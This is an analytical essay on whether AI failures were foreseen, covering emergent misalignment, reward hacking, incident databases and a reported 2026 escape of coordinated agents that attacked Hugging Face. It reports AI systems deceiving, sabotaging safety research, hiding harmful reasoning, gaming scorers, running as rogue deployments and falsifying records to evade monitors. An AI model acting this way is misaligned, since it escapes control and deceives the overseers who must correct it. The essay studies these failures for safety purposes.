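After training on a narrow bad task, GPT-4o gave clearly malicious answers to a selected set of questions 20% of the time, and to a larger set 5.9% of the time, according to Quanta Magazine's *The AI Was Fed Sloppy Code. It Turned Into Something Evil* (2025). The original GPT-4o almost never did. Betley and colleagues named this spread from a narrow task to general bad behavior *emergent misalignment*.

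They then changed one thing at a time. Training on similar code without the flaws did not have this effect, and training on flawed code that the user had requested for a security class mostly did not either. The effect apparently depended on the model giving flawed code to people who had not asked for it and might not notice. Owain Evans, who leads Truthful AI, suggested to 80,000 Hours, a careers charity, that a model has to understand why this is bad before it can generalise from it. That might explain why the insecure code had much less effect on weaker models.

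*Replicating the Emergent Misalignment model suggests it is unfiltered, not unaligned* disputes the interpretation. When the replicators asked their version what it would do as ruler of the world, it said it would make kindness mandatory. Such answers are compatible with the original result, because Betley's model also answered most questions normally. Betley's model also refused to give a recipe for napalm, which a model that was only unfiltered would probably have supplied.

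Before publishing, the group checked whether other researchers would have expected the result. They showed researchers who had not heard of it a long list of possible experimental findings that included the real ones, and asked how surprising each would be. The researchers found the real results highly surprising, especially the mention of Hitler and the hostility to humans. This method controls well for hindsight bias because the participants did not know which findings were real. But the survey was small, and it measured surprise, not the probability that people would have given beforehand.

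After emergent misalignment was published, many people said they had expected it. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, in *On Emergent Misalignment*, doubted most of them. One had predicted that changing some of a model's preferences would unpredictably change others, but even he was surprised by the result. Mowshowitz thought the nearest anticipation was a 2024 paper showing that a single direction in a model's internal activity controls whether it refuses requests. Nobody could have deduced from that paper that training a model on insecure code would lead it to praise Hitler. Evans knew of no theoretical argument that had predicted the effect, so before 2025 this was close to a case of *societal ignorance*.

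The unpredicted failure turned out to be connected to reward hacking, which researchers had foreseen for years without foreseeing this effect. Later in 2025, Anthropic researchers trained a model in realistic coding environments, some of which allowed cheating. As the model learned to cheat, it also began to behave badly in ways unrelated to its tasks and tried to sabotage safety research. In 40% to 80% of its misaligned responses, harmful reasoning ended in a harmless-looking answer, according to *Emergent Abilities in Large Language Models* (2025), so anyone who read only the answers would have missed it. Standard safety training made the model behave well in conversations but not when it worked as an agent. This is an example of distributional shift, which was on the 2016 list.

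Developers have had the warning for almost two years, but it does not identify which training data are dangerous. In *Alignment Forecasting*, Chen, Lee and colleagues (2026) asked AI models to predict from a set of training data whether fine-tuning would increase a particular fault, such as deception. On a test where the fault increased in half the cases, GPT-5.6 Sol was right 48.8% of the time and Claude Fable 5 51.0%, about the same as chance. A forecaster built for the task reached 69.7%.

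Only about 22% of the full set of test cases went wrong. If the purpose-built forecaster were equally accurate on harmful and harmless data, about 39% of its warnings would be correct, roughly the same share as the better of the two sepsis systems. That would be accurate enough to help decide which data to inspect, but not which to discard. *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* (2026) still describes it as an open question why such narrow training has such broad effects.

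### What surprised Ajeya Cotra

METR came fairly close to predicting the Hugging Face attack two months before it happened. Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI had given METR access to their most capable internal models for its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*. METR concluded that agents inside these companies could plausibly start small "rogue deployments", groups of agents running without human knowledge or permission. It expected these to become substantially harder to stop over the following months.

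The agents' hacking ability was not a surprise either. Just after OpenAI disclosed the attack, the research group Epoch AI wrote that expert assessments and hacking tests had already suggested leading models could carry out such an attack, although the exact details would have been hard to predict.

Ajeya Cotra of METR was one of three investigators who, as Greenblatt reports, worked at OpenAI's offices for a total of six days. Writing in Planned Obsolescence, she listed five things she had been wrong about beforehand:

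- **Scale.** She had assumed that a few agents had escaped separately, not that 1,200 were in contact.
- **Communication.** She had expected occasional notes, but the main message board held more than 70,000 messages and files from less than a week.
- **Goals.** She had thought the agents wanted to steal the answers. They had already found a way to work out any answer, and were trying to fool the automatic scorer, which they believed would check how they had got it.
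- **Cooperation.** Some agents risked failing their own task to find out something useful to the others.
- **Concealment.** In about 7% of the transcripts, an agent pretended to run one command while running another.

The agents' goal was closer to the 2016 forecast than to Cotra's guess. Amodei and colleagues had written that an agent might tamper with whatever calculates its score. They had also suggested that a capable agent might notice and avoid a trap set to catch it, while doing harm in less obvious ways. But their examples involved a single robot, and none resembled hundreds of agents making sacrifices for one another.

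This level of concealment was also new in practice. In June 2026, METR's *Documented AI Agent Incidents* included 25 cases in which agents had exceeded their instructions and deceived someone. No agent in those cases had effectively disabled a monitor or erased evidence from its records. A month later, the agents at OpenAI had a working method of falsifying their records, though Cotra saw only small and fairly obvious trials of it.

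Cotra was comparing the findings with what she had inferred from early reports of the attack, so her surprise is not quite a failed forecast. Platformer, a technology newsletter, recalled that she and Helen Toner, then a member of OpenAI's board, had discussed the risks of AI on stage three years earlier, and that several of the scenarios they warned about had since come true. Still, Cotra is a specialist who already knew that agents had broken into Hugging Face, and she greatly underestimated how they had done it.

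OpenAI could have prevented the attack without foreseeing those details. Reliably keeping the agents off the internet would have stopped them whether there were five or 1,200, and whatever they wanted from Hugging Face. The general forecast was enough reason to take that precaution. The details matter more for monitoring, because a monitor that checks each agent separately may miss a plan that many agents share.

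### What incident databases could add

Estimating what share of AI failures someone had predicted would require a large sample, chosen without regard to whether anyone had given a warning, rather than a handful of famous cases. The AI Incident Database, which relies on reports from the public, holds more than 1,000 incidents, according to *Cyber Threat Intelligence for Artificial Intelligence Systems* (2026).

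Researchers have used collections of AI incidents mainly to classify harms. *A Closer Look at the Existing Risks of Generative AI* (2025) cites one study of 321 incidents that classified privacy risks and another of 283 that classified system failures. *From Incidents to Insights* (2025) describes other studies, which examined ethical issues and how different tasks go wrong. No study appears to have recorded whether anyone had warned of each harm beforehand.

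Such a study could work as follows:

1. Draw a random sample of incidents from a fixed period, for example 200 from 2025 and 2026.
2. Add invented incidents that are just as plausible but never happened.
3. Ask people who do not know which are real to search for warnings in documents that predate each incident. They should record separately whether a warning covered the general kind of failure, the mechanism or the particular system.
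4. For each real incident with a warning, find out whether the people responsible had received it.

The invented incidents would show how vague the warnings are. If the searchers found a warning for 80% of the real incidents and 75% of the invented ones, the warnings would be general enough to fit almost any incident. The last step would separate cases where people foresaw a failure and set the warning aside from cases of institutional ignorance. With 200 incidents, a result of 70% would have a margin of error of about 6 percentage points.

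The study would still select by outcome, because it would begin with things that went wrong. Researchers could also work forwards. The AI Incident Database records "issues", which *Lessons for Editors of AI Incidents from the AI Incident Database* (2024) describes as alleged harms that have yet to occur or come to light, and the OECD has a similar category called "hazards". Researchers could take all those recorded in one year and check several years later how many had turned into incidents and how many were probably false alarms.

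Both versions would probably overstate how much people had predicted. *A pragmatic classification framework for AI incident monitoring* (2026) says that people systematically underreport harm from AI. People are probably more likely to recognise and report the kinds of harm they have already heard of. Emergent misalignment, which began as a laboratory finding, might not have counted as an incident.

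### Surprises or ignored warnings

AI progress keeps outrunning forecasts. According to *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025), forecasters in 2021 underestimated how fast AI would improve on tests of mathematics and general knowledge, and AI experts underestimated it by more. This is one argument for expecting more surprises, but these errors were about timing. People may be unprepared for a hazard that arrives five years early even though someone predicted it.

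A better argument is that nobody fully understands these systems. Training on insecure code made GPT-4o behave maliciously but had hardly any effect on GPT-4o mini, a smaller version. A developer who had tried the data on the small model first, to save money, would have concluded that the data were safe. Other data have since produced the effect in small models, but some hazards may appear only in the most capable models, with no earlier case to learn from. METR added that penalising models whenever a monitor catches them cheating may teach them to cheat in ways the monitor misses. Developers could then wrongly believe they had solved the problem.

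Far more people look for hazards in AI than did in earlier technologies. Nobody in 1930 had the job of working out what CFCs might do to the atmosphere, but AI companies employ people to anticipate harms from their models, and outside groups publish lists of risks. Together they will probably miss few dangers. But an executive who receives hundreds of warnings has more reason to ignore any particular one.

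Commercial pressure also makes warnings easier to ignore. METR depends on companies' cooperation, and it let those in its 2026 study withdraw without public notice. It also admitted leaving out some unflattering claims that were neither solidly defensible nor especially relevant. But commercial pressure is only part of the explanation, because cheating models annoy customers, which gives companies a reason to fix them. Reward hacking persisted at several companies anyway, which suggests that it is also hard to fix.

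OpenAI also had less time to respond, with about six weeks to act on its first warning, while asbestos manufacturers had decades. A warning that took two months to reach the right person would have been too late for OpenAI but early enough for asbestos manufacturers. However, people can also notice harm sooner when a technology moves fast. OpenAI noticed GPT-4o's flattery within days, and no asbestos manufacturer could have noticed mesothelioma that quickly. Fast-moving technology is therefore most dangerous where the first harm is large or irreversible.

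Whether a failure counts as predicted also depends on how specifically one describes the event. *Skynet Isn't Sci-Fi* (2026), a commentary from the George Washington University Regulatory Studies Center, separates failures to detect a danger from failures to act on a known one. It puts the Morris worm of 1988 in the first group, on the grounds that nobody had thought such an event plausible. But the researchers who warned about insecure operating systems in 1976 had foreseen the weakness, even though they did not predict the worm.

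So far, the AI failures that caused harm outside a laboratory fit the second answer better. Researchers had described the general problem, and staff had seen signs of it, before both the flattering update and the Hugging Face attack. Emergent misalignment, the clearest surprise, was discovered in an experiment before it was known to have hurt anyone. The closest thing to a real case involves models that Anthropic used internally and had trained to answer every request, including harmful ones. Evans said these models turned out to have some malicious tendencies that the company had not intended.

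That comparison overstates the share of ignored warnings, because nobody tests for hazards that nobody has thought of, and some may already exist unnoticed. But developers can look for hazards without knowing what they are. Betley's group found emergent misalignment by asking a model trained on code what it thought about people and what to do when bored. Asking such questions after every round of training would take very little effort, although developers would have to read the model's reasoning as well as its answers.
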